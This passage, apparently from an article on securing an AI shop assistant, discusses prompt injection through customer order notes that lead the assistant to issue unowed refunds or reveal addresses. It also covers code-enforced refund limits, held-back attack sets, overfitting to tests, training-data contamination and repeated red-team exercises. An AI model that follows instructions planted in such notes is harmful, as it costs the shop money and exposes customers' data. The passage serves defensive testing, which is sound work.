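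The third option is to enforce the refund limit in the payment software. When the assistant requests a 900 dollar refund without staff approval, the software compares the amount with the 100 dollar limit and rejects the request. This check doesn't use the text of the note, so no wording can change the result. The limit will also hold if the vendor replaces the model or if next year's attackers are far more inventive. It can still fail because of an ordinary bug, such as treating 900 dollars as 900 yen, but the shop can test for that directly.

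Only the limit prevents the 900-dollar payment whatever the note says, but the model still follows instructions in strangers' notes. A customer could therefore get a 90-dollar refund that the shop doesn't owe. With a limit of 100 dollars per order, a customer with 30 orders could collect up to 3,000 dollars. A note might also cause the assistant to reveal somebody's address or issue a voucher through different software.

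The shop can also close some of these gaps in code. For example, the software could require staff approval for any refund once the assistant has read a customer's note. This would stop notes from triggering small refunds automatically, but customers with honest complaints would have to wait for staff, who might still believe a false complaint.

Some failures have no equivalent of the payment limit. If a reworded request gets the assistant to give dangerous instructions, the shop can't identify the bad reply by checking a number in a database. It has to rely on training and filters, so whether a fix generalises matters most for these failures.

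### Holding some attacks back

The simplest way to check a fix is to withhold some variants of the attack from the developers making the fix. Suppose the testers write 40 working versions of the malicious note, give the developers 10 and keep 30. If all 10 fail after the fix but 12 of the 30 withheld notes still work, the fix is partly specific to the 10 the developers saw.

It's better for the testers to hold back whole groups of notes than to choose the 30 at random. A group could be every note in one language, every note that poses as a message from staff, or every attack that arrives through a different field. If all 40 notes use the same few tricks, a random selection will closely resemble the notes the developers received. In *Rapid Response*, the method that blocked text patterns looked good until the researchers tried variants that differed in kind.

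Held-back notes also become less useful over time. Once developers read one to find out why it worked, it is no longer a fresh test, just like the 10 they were given, and the testers need to replace it. Even pass or fail results alone give developers information they can use if they can try often enough. Suppose each of the 30 notes still has a 10% chance of working after a weak fix. All 30 will fail by luck about 4% of the time, and the weak fix will pass. If the developers submit up to 20 equally weak fixes and keep the first that passes, they have about a 58% chance of getting one through, assuming the results are independent. The testers should therefore limit the number of tries and use new notes for the final check.

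Companies that train models also risk including test attacks in the training data. Anthropic tests browser agents in 110 environments that its models never see in training. Without extra safeguards, attacks there succeeded 6.04% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.64% against Fable 5.1. This is reasonable evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar settings, but not that it extends to new attackers, because the attacks came from earlier tests of another model.

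Gray Swan gives AI companies the contest attacks on their own models and on open-weight models so they can train defences. It holds back the rest to protect later tests (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). The separation isn't complete, because one attack template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company could train on some versions of it and then meet others in the held-back set. Holding back every attack built on the template would make the test stricter.

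New exercises are the remaining safeguard, and a shop can run them on a smaller scale than Gray Swan's planned quarterly contests. It could hire two outsiders for a few days every six months and after any major change, keep the regression suite from them, and ask them to try to get money they aren't owed. The shop would then add their findings to the suite, and the next exercise would need new attacks.

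If the shop keeps a copy of last year's assistant, it can use the same exercise to test whether a year of fixes has generalised. Both versions should run on the current model, or the vendor's improvements will look like the shop's. Outsiders who don't know which version is which get the same goals and time on each, and half of them start with the old version.

Suppose the outsiders typically need two hours to find a severe failure in the old version of the assistant. If they also need two hours with the new one, the fixes have protected the shop only against the failures it had already found. If they need three days, and the assistant still pays the refunds customers are owed, it has become harder to break. The shop should then check which attacks became harder. If the outsiders now struggle only with attacks through order notes, the fixes have generalised across wordings of one attack. The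 result would be much more impressive if they also struggled with routes that nobody had added to the suite.
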